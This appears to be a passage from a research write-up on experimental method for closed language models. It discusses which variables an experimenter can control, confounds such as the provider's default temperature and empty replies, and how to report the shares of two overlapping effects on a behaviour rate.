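On a closed model, an experimenter can still vary the need for action, the kind of task and the system message. They can also partly control the turn format by having commands go through the provider's tool interface or appear as plain text. These controls are enough to compare the trait and persona explanations and to look for some turn-format artifacts.

Experimenters often cannot set the temperature. In the librarian study, the researchers could not use the planned temperature with either model, so they used each provider's default. Without control over temperature or access to the end-of-turn logit, an experimenter cannot estimate h or s, or rule out a decoding artifact. The experimenter should interleave runs from the different arms, because a provider may update the model partway through the experiment.

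Missing replies can also distort the results. In the librarian study, six of GPT-5.5's replies were empty because they reached the length limit. All six were on one task, and four were under the same engineer persona. Counting them as decisions not to act would have made that persona look restrained.

### Reporting shares when effects overlap

In set 4, the hesitant character alone lowers X's rate from 40% to 25%, a fall of 15 points, and the second format alone lowers it to 24%, a fall of 16. Together they lower it to 14%, a fall of 26 points, which is less than the 31 we would see if the two effects added.

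The character's share therefore depends on the order of subtraction. The character accounts for 15 of the 26 points (58%) if it is subtracted first, but only 10 (38%) if the format is subtracted first. Averaging the two orders gives 48% for the character and 52% for the format. In log-odds, the two effects add, and the shares are again about 48% and 52%.

The most useful report would give all four rates, the share under each order, and the average. A share also depends on how strong the experimenter made each change. A more vivid profile might lower the rate to 15% and give the character a larger share, even if the model's normal behavior were the same. The remaining 14% is also not the part due to a trait, since another character or layout might have reduced it further.
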